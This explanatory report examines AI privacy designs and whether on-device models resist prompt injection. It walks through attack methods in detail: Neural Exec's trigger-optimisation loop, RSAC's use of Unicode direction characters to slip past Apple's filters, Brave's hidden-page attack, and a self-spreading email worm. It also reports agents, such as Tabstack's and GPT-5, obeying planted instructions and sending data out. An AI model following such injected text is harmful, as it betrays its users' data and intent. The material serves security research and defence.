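The new Siri, released with iOS 27 in September 2026, can handle a request on the phone, on Apple's servers or on Google's. Before the launch, 9to5Mac's *Privacy may still be Apple's savior* (2026) described Apple's aim as using the most private option that can do the job and moving to a less private one only when necessary. Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes Apple's executives describing a different aim, which is to give each request to whichever model offers the best response with the least delay. The two rules would often lead to the same choice, because the phone is usually quickest for simple tasks. They would differ when the phone could give an adequate answer but a server could give a better one, because only the second rule would send the request to the server.

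Users have limited control over whether their requests are processed on the device or on a server. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer site, someone asked whether an organisation could allow the on-device features and block everything that uses a server. An Apple product manager replied that there was no such control, although organisations can turn off individual features. Users can also now start a Siri request more easily by accident. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access in iOS 27*, notes that Apple has merged Siri with Spotlight, the phone's search box, so someone looking for an app or a contact also invokes Siri.

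Apple sometimes tells users that their data will go to Google Cloud and asks for permission. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google Cloud* describes this message, which appeared in July for tools that generate shapes in Apple's office apps on iOS 26 and for similar features in the Freeform drawing app on iOS 27. Cult of Mac's *Apple just added a Google Cloud warning for your iPhone’s AI features* also links the message to selected image and shape tools.

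9to5Mac does not report seeing the permission message for a Siri request, even though the tasks Apple assigns to Google's servers include those in which Siri uses tools. Apple might therefore ask permission for a drawing but not for a task involving the user's email, or it might ask for both. Users can check afterwards in Apple's optional log, which also records requests sent through extensions that connect Siri to other AI services.

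### Google's and WhatsApp's versions

Google announced its private cloud, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's AI chips in a sealed environment, and the phone checks the servers before sending them anything. Early uses included Magic Cue, which offers Pixel owners relevant information during calls and chats. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design for Google and concluded that it robustly limited the risk of exposure, unless Google as a whole organisation decided to expose the data. Apple's public log is meant to address that kind of risk by making it hard for even the whole company to change the software secretly. NCC Group also found that timing clues could identify some users of Google's system in certain conditions, which Google considered a low risk.

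Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025 and used it that June to summarise unread messages. It resembles PCC, with attestation, anonymous credentials and a relay run by another company. But WhatsApp messages were already end-to-end encrypted, so Meta's servers could not read them. Private Processing is a clear improvement on pasting those messages into an ordinary chatbot, but compared with just reading them, it adds a new place where they exist in readable form. The feature is optional, which makes the extra exposure easier to accept.

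### Attacks on the protected hardware

All these systems depend on hardware that protects secret data from people with physical access to it. In autumn 2025, three groups of researchers showed that widely used Intel and AMD server processors do not always provide this protection.

These processors encrypt data before sending it to the memory chips. To keep memory fast, they use a method that always produces the same encrypted data when the same data is written to the same address. Someone who can watch or alter the signals between the processor and the memory can exploit this without breaking the encryption.

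- **Battering RAM**, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device costing about $50 to redirect memory signals. It defeated Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two kinds of trusted execution environment, on servers with the older DDR4 memory.
- **WireTap**, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded signals on a DDR4 server and recovered the secret key that SGX uses for attestation. The equipment cost about $1,000.
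- **TEE.fail**, from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix, extended this approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers, for less than $1,000. It worked against Intel's TDX as well as AMD's SEV-SNP. With the stolen attestation keys, the researchers could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and they also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing.

The equipment is cheap, but the attacker has to open the server, fit a device beside its memory and, for TEE.fail, control its operating system. Few outside hackers could do this. A technician at the data centre might be able to, as might a government agency that could compel the provider to help, and private cloud inference is supposed to guard against both.

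Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to stop physical attacks. Researchers often exclude such attacks too. Huang and colleagues leave out physical, side-channel and supply-chain attacks, and describe this as standard practice. This is a reasonable way to define a product, but a customer who hears that "not even the operator" can read a request may not realise that the operator is assumed not to physically tamper with the server.

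Apple does not make this exclusion. It designed the original PCC assuming that a sophisticated attacker might get hold of a server and extract the data it was processing. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, fits a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor further checks at the data centre. Non-targetability limits what an attacker gains from compromising one machine. These servers use Apple's own chips, which none of the three attacks targeted.

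The Google servers are more exposed to these attacks because they rely on TDX and NVIDIA's protections. Apple's second root of trust should help against a stolen Intel key, and its hardware ledger should help against a substituted machine. TEE.fail came out before Apple announced the extension, so it did not test either defence. A phone does all of its own work on hardware its owner is holding, which remains a real advantage for someone who fears a determined state or a corrupt insider.

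### What encrypted traffic gives away

An eavesdropper can learn about a chatbot's encrypted answers without access to the server. Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece. In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University used these sizes to work out the length of each token in an assistant's answer. They then used a language model to guess the text, reconstructing 29% of the answers and inferring the topic of 55%.

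In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft tried something simpler, detecting whether a conversation was about a chosen topic. They asked chatbots about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings, mixed these with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained software to recognise the traffic from the money-laundering questions. For many of the 28 models they tested, the software scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations it finds with how often the conversations it flags are on the topic. In a harder simulation, only one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic. For many models, the software could still be set to catch 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

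This attacker only needs to watch the user's traffic, as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could. They have to choose the topic in advance, and they don't recover the text. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random amounts of filler to the answers, and Microsoft judged that the attack was then no longer a practical risk. The researchers also tested grouping several tokens together and sending dummy data, but none of the defences removed the leak completely.

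The study covered ordinary cloud services, so its figures don't apply directly to PCC or its rivals. But attestation doesn't hide the size of an answer, and a relay that hides the user's address from Apple doesn't hide the traffic from the owner of the Wi-Fi. Unlike a model on the phone, a private cloud therefore needs separate protection against traffic analysis.

### Hostile text on a verified server

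Apart from traffic analysis, all these protections and attacks concern the operator of a server and people who break into it. A stranger who writes an email for the assistant to summarise is neither, because the email reaches the server as part of the user's request and the server passes it to the model, as the published software should.

Apple promises that Private Cloud Compute (PCC) will use a person's data only for operations the person requested. The hardware can enforce much of this by blocking unapproved programs and preventing staff from seeing the data. But it can't determine whether the model forwarded an email because the owner asked or because a stranger's message contained an instruction to do so. Scientific American makes the same point about encryption, which can't stop Siri from misusing access it already has. The privacy protections may also make such attacks harder to investigate,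 since Apple's staff can't read the requests to look for planted instructions.

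## The case that prompt injection works wherever the model runs

Someone can accept that on-device processing and private clouds keep data away from companies, and still think that neither helps against prompt injection. The argument for this view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model reads trusted instructions and outside content in one stream, the context window.
2. Nothing in that stream reliably marks which text is which.
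3. Moving the computation from a server to the user's device, or back, changes neither of these facts.
4. Therefore, location alone gives no protection against prompt injection.

A stranger's email contains the same words on a phone as in a data centre. A model with the same parameters and the same text in its context window will also compute practically the same next-token probabilities on either machine, so running it locally should not by itself prevent prompt injection. Local products might still be safer for other reasons, such as having fewer tools.

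### How the idea developed

The company Preamble privately reported the basic flaw to OpenAI in May 2022, according to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Willison named the flaw "prompt injection" that September. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted to having "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection" and contrasted it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a text field, such as one on a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

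Greshake and colleagues extended the idea to indirect prompt injection in 2023. Besides testing Bing Chat, they built a mock assistant on GPT-4 that could read and send email, look up contacts and save notes. A hostile email made the assistant forward that email to the user's contacts, whose assistants it could also infect. In another test, the assistant saved part of the attacker's instructions in its notes. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, which put it back under the attacker's control. All the tools returned prepared content, so the attacks affected no real accounts.

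Greshake and colleagues concluded that in language models "the data and instruction modalities are not disentangled". They also wrote that even an offline model that reads personal files could take in hostile instructions if an attacker tampered with those files, though they did not test an offline model.

### Whether anything can mark the difference

Most of the research concerns the second premise. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. SQL has a strict grammar, so software can tell commands from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

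*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) proves in three steps that a model of the usual design can't guarantee perfect protection against prompt injection.

The first concerns whether the model can recover who wrote a passage. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and it uses the same list for "the" or "send" whether the developer or a stranger wrote the word. Suppose someone sees only the model's internal numbers and has to guess whether they came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The best possible guesser is wrong with probability

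½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of numbers are. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the guesser is wrong 1% of the time. That sounds small, but an attacker can keep rewriting a message in search of a version that falls within the 1%.

Second, untrusted text affects the model's decisions. At each stage, the model updates its internal values using a weighted sum over the text it has read. The sum that leads to a decision such as "call the email tool" normally includes terms from the untrusted text. Third, training covers a limited number of examples, but an attacker can disguise the same request in endless ways, such as with look-alike characters or a different encoding.

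The argument is weakest at its first step. Pant and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that trusted and untrusted text still overlap in the model's later stages, which combine every word with its context. The assumption is reasonable, since researchers have found nonsense strings that make many models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. But the theorem only rules out guaranteed protection. It doesn't establish how often attacks succeed, which could be rarely. It also doesn't cover systems that process the two kinds of text separately, or that leave decisions about tools to a program outside the model. The proof doesn't depend on the machine that runs the model, so the result applies equally to a laptop and a data centre.

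*ASIDE* (2025) challenges the second premise. It describes a model design that rotates the numbers representing each token of data, so that "send" in a stranger's email starts out with different numbers from "send" in the owner's request. An attacker can't fake this by typing a label. Models with this design separated instructions from data better than ordinary ones, even without special safety training. However, the model still has to learn to treat the two differently, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists separating instructions from data, "if attainable", as an open research problem. If a design like ASIDE did succeed, the second premise would be false, but developers could use the design on a phone or a server, so the user's protection still wouldn't come from where the model runs.

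Sahar Abdelnabi, one of the researchers behind the 2023 paper, now argues that even perfect marking wouldn't be enough. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. Marking would show the assistant that this sentence came from outside, but not whether it is true. An assistant that ignores all such claims will also reject genuine approvals.

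They tested this with 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had permission to send a reply, and the other said only that an automatic reply would be fine. In one condition, the user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should never have replied. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, replied to 54% of the emails that claimed permission and 50% of the others. A version with extra training against prompt injection did worse, replying to 88% and 85%. The developer's instructions in the test allowed some replies the user hadn't requested, such as those supported by an organisation's policy, and this probably encouraged both models to reply more often. Even so, the extra training hadn't taught the model to work out what its user wanted.

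Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that assistants were more vulnerable to improper requests when they lacked a history of earlier interactions. This may give local assistants an advantage, because a phone holds years of messages and appointments that might help an assistant spot a false claim. But a cloud assistant with access to the same history could make the same check, and an attacker could plant false evidence in the history.

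### Brave's test of a cloud product and a local one

In June 2026, Brave published attacks on two products that run their models in different places. Mozilla's Tabstack is a cloud service that lets AI agents browse the web. Cotypist is a Mac program that suggests the user's next words in almost any application. Its developer says on Product Hunt that its default model is Google's Gemma 4 E2B, which runs on the Mac.

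The researchers gave Tabstack an ordinary task, "Summarize this page." They controlled the page and had added instructions in text that a human visitor couldn't see. The instructions told the agent to open a form on another site, type in the conversation history and submit it without asking for permission. The agent did all of this and never summarised the page. In its reasoning log, it described the other site as a "secondary resource for the summarization process", so it had treated the hidden instructions as part of the task. The stolen conversation contained little beyond the request and the agent's own actions, but a real user's might contain much more.

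To test Cotypist, the researchers put an instruction in a document on the Mac. When they typed about the weather in London, Cotypist suggested "BANANA" as the next word.

| | Tabstack | Cotypist |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model ran | Cloud servers | The user's Mac |
| Where the hostile text was | A web page | A local document |
| What the product could do | Open pages, fill in forms and submit them | Suggest words |
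| What the user had to do for the attack to take effect | Nothing after making the request | Press Tab to accept the suggestion |
| What Brave showed | The conversation arriving at the researchers' server | "BANANA" as a suggested word |

In both cases, the product put outside text into the same context window as the user's own words, and the model followed an instruction the user hadn't given.

Cotypist reads more than local documents, which may seem harder for a stranger to reach than web pages. Cotypist's *What happens on your Mac, stays on your Mac* explains that, with the user's permission, the program looks at the text around the box they are typing in so that it can match the tone of an email they are answering. If the user began replying to the stranger's email, the hostile line could therefore enter the context window without anyone saving a file.

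Brave also reported that the injected instructions could make Cotypist suggest the user's credentials, such as passwords. This part of the study is less convincing because Brave describes it as a result in one place and as a risk in another, and the only example it shows is "BANANA". According to Cotypist, macOS blocks the program from reading password fields unless the user chooses to reveal the password, and the program ignores password managers. Cotypist could still see a password in a note or a settings file on the screen. If it then suggested that password, the attacker would get it only if the user accepted the suggestion in a message or document that the attacker could read.

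### What the evidence supports

Brave's study disproves the idea that local models are immune, since one counterexample is enough. It can't show how location affects the risk, because the two products also differ in their models, tasks and powers. A fair comparison would run the same model with the same tools and the same hostile text in both places. Brave also doesn't report how many attempts it made or how many failed. This matters especially for autocomplete. Greshake and colleagues managed to change the code that GitHub Copilot suggested, but their attack was "very sensitive to context" and worked much less well inside larger programs.

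Larger studies give success rates, though not for Cotypist or Tabstack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the model do something harmful and keep its final answer from revealing this. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often per attempt.

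Newer models resist human attackers better, but automated attackers have improved too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave a team of AI agents up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios to make a model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. The most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attacks in about two-thirds of the scenarios, with Google's additional defences outside the model switched off. An older Gemini model and three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, withstood them in almost none. The researchers ran the open-weight models on hosted servers, which evidently didn't protect them from the attacks.

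These results support the third premise when the same model moves from the cloud to a phone, which is the comparison the argument needs. But moving a product onto a phone usually means using a smaller model, and the choice of model greatly affects how often attacks succeed. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), attacks on three small open models succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

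Brave has a commercial interest in this subject. Its browser competes with Mozilla's Firefox, and Chaikin and Sahib wrote in *Agentic Browser Security* that Brave was developing its own assistant to browse the web for users. PiunikaWeb notes that Brave had previously reported similar flaws in two other rivals, Opera Neon and Perplexity's Comet. But Mozilla and Cotypist both confirmed that Brave had described their products accurately. Although Mozilla had good reason to dispute the account, its *Hardening AI Web Agents* describes the same attack and gives the same cause, a "single, flat text window" that mixes the user's wishes with other people's text.

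Apple's advice to developers is perhaps better evidence that prompt injection affects local models, because Apple has so much invested in on-device AI. In the conference talk *Secure your app* (2026), Apple engineers build an example assistant that uses the company's on-device model. They warn that anyone could send the user a calendar invitation containing hostile instructions, and that the model might follow them. They recommend marking such text as untrusted but call this protection "probabilistic", since an attacker may find words that defeat it.

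### Limiting what a local model can do

Supporters of local AI reasonably reply that users care about the harm an attack does, and a model that can only suggest words can do much less harm than one that can submit forms. NowSecure's *iOS 27 security* (2026) takes roughly this position on Apple's on-device model, which the security company considers open to prompt injection but less likely to leak data. Brave agrees that Cotypist was the less dangerous of its two products. Where a model runs can also influence what it is able to do. A developer of an offline autocomplete tool has little reason to let it browse the web, while a cloud browsing service has to be able to open pages.

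The reply holds only for products that have few powers, and developers can give a local model many. Apple's tea assistant runs on the device and can spend the user's money and post in public. A cloud service can have almost no powers, like software that only summarises CVs. After Brave's report, Mozilla restricted the forms that Tabstack can fill in and submit, but left the service in the cloud. Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out can occur on a device or in the cloud.

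Where a model runs can affect how dangerous prompt injection is, because it can influence which capabilities a developer includes. This narrows the argument, but its conclusion that location alone doesn't prevent prompt injection still holds. Brave takes a compatible view, that a product's design changes the form of the risk but doesn't remove it.

It can also be hard to tell which powers are safe. Cotypist's user has to press Tab to accept a suggestion, so they can reject "BANANA", but they might not notice one wrong digit in an account number, especially after accepting dozens of good suggestions that day. Apple's engineers give a less obvious example, a tool that sets a timer for brewing tea. The timer itself is nearly harmless, but the model can give it a label, and an attacker could get the model to write hostile instructions in that label. When the user later asks the assistant to list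 the timers, the assistant reads those instructions back into its context window.

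## Whether on-device models are easier to hijack than cloud models

Phones usually run much smaller models than company servers do, and an attacker can buy the same phone as the target and practise on it. The argument that location makes no difference to prompt injection compares the same model on two machines, but phone owners can rarely choose between a phone and a server running the same model.

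### Why a local model might be the easier target

OpenClaw, which makes software for running a personal AI agent, calls smaller and older models "markedly easier to steer" in its security documentation and advises against giving them tools or letting them read "untrusted inboxes". It considers small models usually fine for a chat assistant that has no tools and reads only trusted text.

A small model may be worse than a large one at working out who wrote a passage and whether the user would want the model to obey it. To fit a model on a phone, developers often compress it by storing each parameter less precisely. *MOMAT* (2026), a paper on defending compressed models, argues that this makes them more likely to mistake hostile text for harmless text. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) found small models more vulnerable than large ones to jailbreaking, which suggests but doesn't prove that they are also more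 vulnerable to prompt injection.

Attackers can also test a local model without being watched. Someone attacking a cloud chatbot has to send every attempt to the provider, which may notice thousands of strange requests and block the account. With a local model, they can make as many attempts as they like offline, then use only the version that works on real targets. A private cloud also lacks some of this protection, because its operator can't read the attempts.

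An attacker has the third advantage only if they can get the model's parameters, also called its weights. Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has the weights, and black-box if the attacker can only send text and read the replies. A black-box attacker has to keep rewording the message and trying again, while a white-box attacker can calculate which changes of wording would make the model more likely to follow the attacker's instructions.

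### How Neural Exec learns a trigger

*Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) turned this calculation into a general method. It divides an injection into a payload, which is the instruction the attacker wants carried out, and a trigger, which is the text that gets the model to treat the payload as an instruction. People usually write triggers by hand, with phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but Neural Exec searches for better ones.

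Let y be the answer the model gives when it receives the payload alone. The search looks for a trigger that maximises the average of

log P(y | task + innocent text + trigger + payload)

so that the model answers the payload as if the surrounding task weren't there. It works roughly as follows:

1. Start with random tokens, or with a trigger that somebody wrote by hand.
2. Put the trigger around a randomly chosen payload, and place both at a random point in some innocent text that the model has to summarise, translate or otherwise process.
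3. Use the weights to estimate, for each token in the trigger, which replacements would make y more likely.
4. Try a batch of these replacements and keep the best one.
5. Repeat, usually 150 to 250 times.

The payloads come from a set of about 50,000 instructions, and the tasks from about a million possible combinations. Because of this variety, an attacker can learn the trigger once and then attach any instruction to it, without knowing what the victim will ask the model to do.

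The researchers tested triggers of 20 tokens on four open models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. The triggers worked 91% of the time on average, and at least twice as often as the best of 12 handwritten ones. The 20-token triggers look like gibberish to humans, with scraps of code and near-copies of the markers that separate the user's words from the rest of the prompt.

A trigger learned on one model often fails on another. The trigger learned on OpenChat3.5 did worse than the best handwritten trigger on two of the three other open models. Triggers transferred better when the search started from a handwritten phrase. Pasquini and colleagues also wrote a new trigger by hand, based on patterns in the learned ones, and it worked on GPT-4 about five times as often as earlier handwritten triggers. So white-box research can help a black-box attacker, though much less than having the target's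 weights would.

Poor transfer between models is less of an obstacle when the target is a phone, because every phone of the same type and software version may run the same model. An attacker who finds a trigger on one phone can then expect it to work on the others.

However, white-box attacks depend on whether a company has published the weights, which has little to do with where the model runs. Pasquini and colleagues also attacked HuggingChat, a cloud chatbot running the open model Mixtral. They hid a trigger on Pasquini's personal web page, with an instruction to say that Pasquini did not exist and recommend looking for Spiderman instead. When they asked the chatbot who Pasquini was, it read the page and followed the instruction. A company can also put a model on millions of phones and try to keep the weights secret.

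### How well Apple guards its model

Apps reach Apple's on-device language model through the operating system, sending it text and receiving answers. As far as RSAC's researchers could tell, neither apps nor users can read the model's weights. One filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and another checks each answer before it reaches the app. People who download an open model and run it themselves have no such filters unless they add them.

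Some developers have had access to the weights of Apple's on-device model. For iOS 26 and the matching Mac software, Apple offered a toolkit for training adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that specialise the model for one app. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, members of its developer programme could download the base model's files and run them on a Mac or Linux machine. Training an adapter uses much the same kind of calculation as Neural Exec, so an attacker with a developer account could probably have run a white-box search on Apple's model. A reply in the developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirms that Apple ended support for adapters with iOS 27.

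Apple also ships hundreds of smaller models for jobs such as filtering text messages. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files from Apple software and devices, and could read learned parameters in 368 of them. They did not extract the language model, but their work shows how much an attacker can learn from files that a company has to deliver to its customers. They also found that adding invisible characters to messages changed how one text-message filter classified them in 13 of 20 cases.

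### RSAC's attack on Apple's on-device model

In April 2026, the organisers of the RSAC security conference published *Rotten Apples*, which describes an attack on Apple's language model. In the attack, an app uses the model to process emails, web pages or PDFs. An attacker who controls part of one of these documents hides an instruction in it, aiming to make the model produce harmful text that Apple's two filters would normally block. The attack succeeds only if the model follows the instruction and the result gets past both filters.

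For the first part, the researchers used a trigger made with Neural Exec, a method that team member Pasquini had helped invent. They don't explain how they obtained a trigger for Apple's model. They may have used the developer files, adapted a trigger from an open model or done something else.

For the second part, the researchers used control characters in Unicode, the standard for encoding text. These characters change the direction in which a screen displays letters, for languages that run from right to left, such as Arabic. The researchers had the model write the forbidden sentence backwards, together with one of these characters. The filters did not block the backwards text, and the screen then displayed it in readable order. Attackers have used similar tricks on other filters for years.

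To test the combination, the researchers prepared three collections of text:

- tasks that an app might give the model, such as changing a document to American spelling
- offensive or harmful sentences, which they wrote themselves
- paragraphs from random Wikipedia articles, to stand in for the innocent part of a document

For each trial, the researchers drew one item from each collection, hid the attack in the Wikipedia text and sent everything to the model through Apple's normal interface. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 trials (95% confidence interval: about 67% to 83%). The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, so the success rate could be different in a real app with its own instructions and safeguards.

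The experiment showed that a stranger's text could make the model display a sentence the stranger had chosen. This is a serious failure because people may trust a message that appears inside a familiar app. The affected model is also the one Apple presents as its most private option. RSAC saw no sign that criminals had used the attack, and Apple strengthened its software against it in iOS 26.4.

RSAC's non-technical summary, *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, suggests that an attacker might have been able to get health data from the SmartGym fitness app, or family videos edited with VLLO. Neither the summary nor RSAC's technical account describes a test in which this happened. To steal health records, an attacker would need an app that lets the model read them and some way of getting them out. Apple's on-device model can call tools, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language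 Models* (2025), so such an app is possible. But the technical account says only that the damage would depend on the data and functions a developer had given the model, along with any other defences.

Stealing data might even be easier in one respect. RSAC needed the backwards text because its test sentences were offensive and the filters screen for harmful content. An instruction to look up a user's weight and include it in a message isn't offensive, so such filters might let it through undisguised.

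RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people already used apps that could expose them to the attack. The researchers counted App Store reviews for the apps that Apple had publicly named as using the on-device model in September 2025. They assumed that 0.5% to 5% of customers write a review, so an app with 1,000 reviews would have 20,000 to 200,000 customers. They then estimated how many of those customers had downloaded a version recent enough to include Apple's model.

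The assumption about reviews is enough by itself to make the top of the range ten times the bottom. The estimate also leaves out apps that Apple didn't name and includes apps that nobody had shown to be vulnerable. It roughly indicates how many people used the model through these apps, but not how many of them could have had their data taken by an attacker.

heise online's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* attributed the problem mainly to Apple's use of weaker local models. That may be right, but the experiment can't show it, because RSAC did not report running the same attack on a cloud model.

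### CyCraft's test with fixed attacks

An earlier test made Apple's model look fairly strong. In June 2025, the Taiwanese security company CyCraft ran 196 injection attempts against it on a Mac running a test version of the new operating system. According to CyCraft's *A First Look*, Apple's model blocked 70.4% of the attempts. GPT-4.1-nano, a small cloud model from OpenAI, blocked 69.5%, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, an open model about the same size as Apple's, blocked 55.1%.

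Apple's model and GPT-4.1-nano differed by about two attempts out of 196, far too few to show that either is better. Apple's lead over Llama is large enough to be meaningful. But Apple's result includes the effect of its filters, because CyCraft counted a filter error as a successful block. The test therefore compares Apple's whole system with other models and doesn't show how well Apple's model would do alone.

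The two Apple tests measured different things, so their results don't show that attacks became more successful between the first test in 2025, when 30% got through, and the second a few months later, when 76% did.

| | CyCraft | RSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Attack text | 196 existing prompts, the same for every model | A learned trigger, plus a trick aimed at Apple's filters |
| Where it was | In the user's own message | Inside a document the app was processing |
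| What counted as success | Overriding the developer's rules | Displaying a sentence chosen by the attacker |
| Who decided | Another AI model, with filter errors counted as blocks | The researchers, by checking the model's output |
| Result for Apple | 70.4% blocked | 76% succeeded |

The biggest difference is in the attack text. Fixed prompts test a model against attacks that people have already written, mostly with other models in mind. To optimise an attack, someone studies one system and keeps working until they find a weakness. A model could therefore block every prompt on a fixed list and still be hijacked by a determined attacker.

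CyCraft's jailbreak tests show how much results can differ between fixed prompts and prompts that adapt to a model's answers. Apple's model scored 99.5% on a fixed set of 2,280 jailbreak prompts. CyCraft then took 50 harmful requests and had another AI model repeatedly rewrite each one in response to the answers it got. In 13 of the 50 cases, Apple's model eventually gave technically detailed answers that CyCraft thought an attacker could use. The second result is much less reassuring, although the tests were scored differently and aren't strictly comparable.

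### The same injections on small and large models

A fair comparison needs the same attacks on both kinds of model. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, making 600 attempts on each. The attacks hid instructions in material that the model had to turn into industrial documents, such as safety sheets. The small models followed the hidden instructions far more often than Claude Sonnet did, a gap that suggests small models are easier to hijack. GPT-4o fell between them, following the instructions in 56% of attempts.

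The large models shared a weakness that the averages don't show. When the hidden text told the model to change a fact in the document, GPT-4o obeyed every time and Claude Sonnet 45% of the time, though Claude was much better at rejecting cruder attacks. The researchers suggest that a request to change a fact looks like an ordinary correction, whereas an order to ignore earlier instructions is obviously suspicious.

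A larger study, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), found no such clear divide. It tested 19 models on 40 computing tasks, such as fixing software or organising files, with hostile instructions planted in the files and program output that the models had to read. Another AI model judged whether each attack had worked. The table shows ten of the models, from most to least resistant.

| Model | Open weights? | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody was attacking |
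|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | No | 8.4% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.4% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 10.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 12.6% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 13.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 22.0% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 25.7% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 | No | 26.3% | 92.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 29.9% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | No | 41.9% | 92.5% |

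Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a good phone. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated the hostile instructions as a necessary part of the job, carried them out, and then finished the user's task. The table leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest attack success rate, because a spending limit cut many of its runs short.

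The last column matters because a weak model may fail to carry out the attacker's instructions for the same reason it fails at the user's task. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that 31% of indirect attacks succeeded against an open model with 120 billion parameters, compared with 66% against GPT-5.2, partly because the open model couldn't keep track of enough text and missed the injected instructions. That limitation shouldn't count as security, but it also doesn't explain the result for Qwen3-4B, which completed as many tasks as GPT-5 Nano.

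### Size, training and filtering

If size were the main cause, larger models should resist attacks better than smaller ones from the same family, and some do. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the larger Llama and Gemma models did better than the smaller ones. Dziemian and colleagues found the same pattern in Anthropic's models, where attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. OpenClaw cites these figures to support its advice, though all three are cloud models.

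In other studies, smaller models were not consistently easier to hijack. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 47% of the time on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 42.5% on one twice the size, but only 27% on a Llama model with 8 billion. In *RIPA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters followed every injected instruction. An older Llama model with 8 billion followed none of the 100 direct overrides, but it followed every attack that imitated the prompt's formatting. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models using a collection of 194,331 attacks written by the public and found no correlation between size and security.

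Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability in resisting hijacking. The DTap results support this, since indirect attacks succeeded 9.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 66% of the time against GPT-5.2, although both are large cloud models from leading companies. Bazinska and colleagues also found that models were more secure when they reasoned before answering. This could put phones at a disadvantage, because reasoning takes more computing time and battery power.

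Filtering seems to explain less, at least with the filters researchers have tested. On a set of attacks chosen because they usually worked, Nguyen and colleagues found that adding a separate model to screen for harmful text reduced the success rate from 58% to about 44%. Warning the model not to follow instructions in files reduced it to 14%, and to 1.4% for the small Qwen3-4B. The attacks were fixed, so an attacker who knew about the warning might get around it.

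Some differences come from the software around the model. Prompts contain markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends, and an attacker can type imitations of them into an email. OpenClaw warns that programs for running local models sometimes treat these imitations as real, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic remove them from requests on their servers. This weakness in some local setups is an ordinary software fault that developers can fix. In *SecureGARD* (2026), a program outside the model decided which actions to allow, and no attack succeeded with any of the five models tested. The drawback was that even the best model completed only 61% of its tasks when nobody was attacking.

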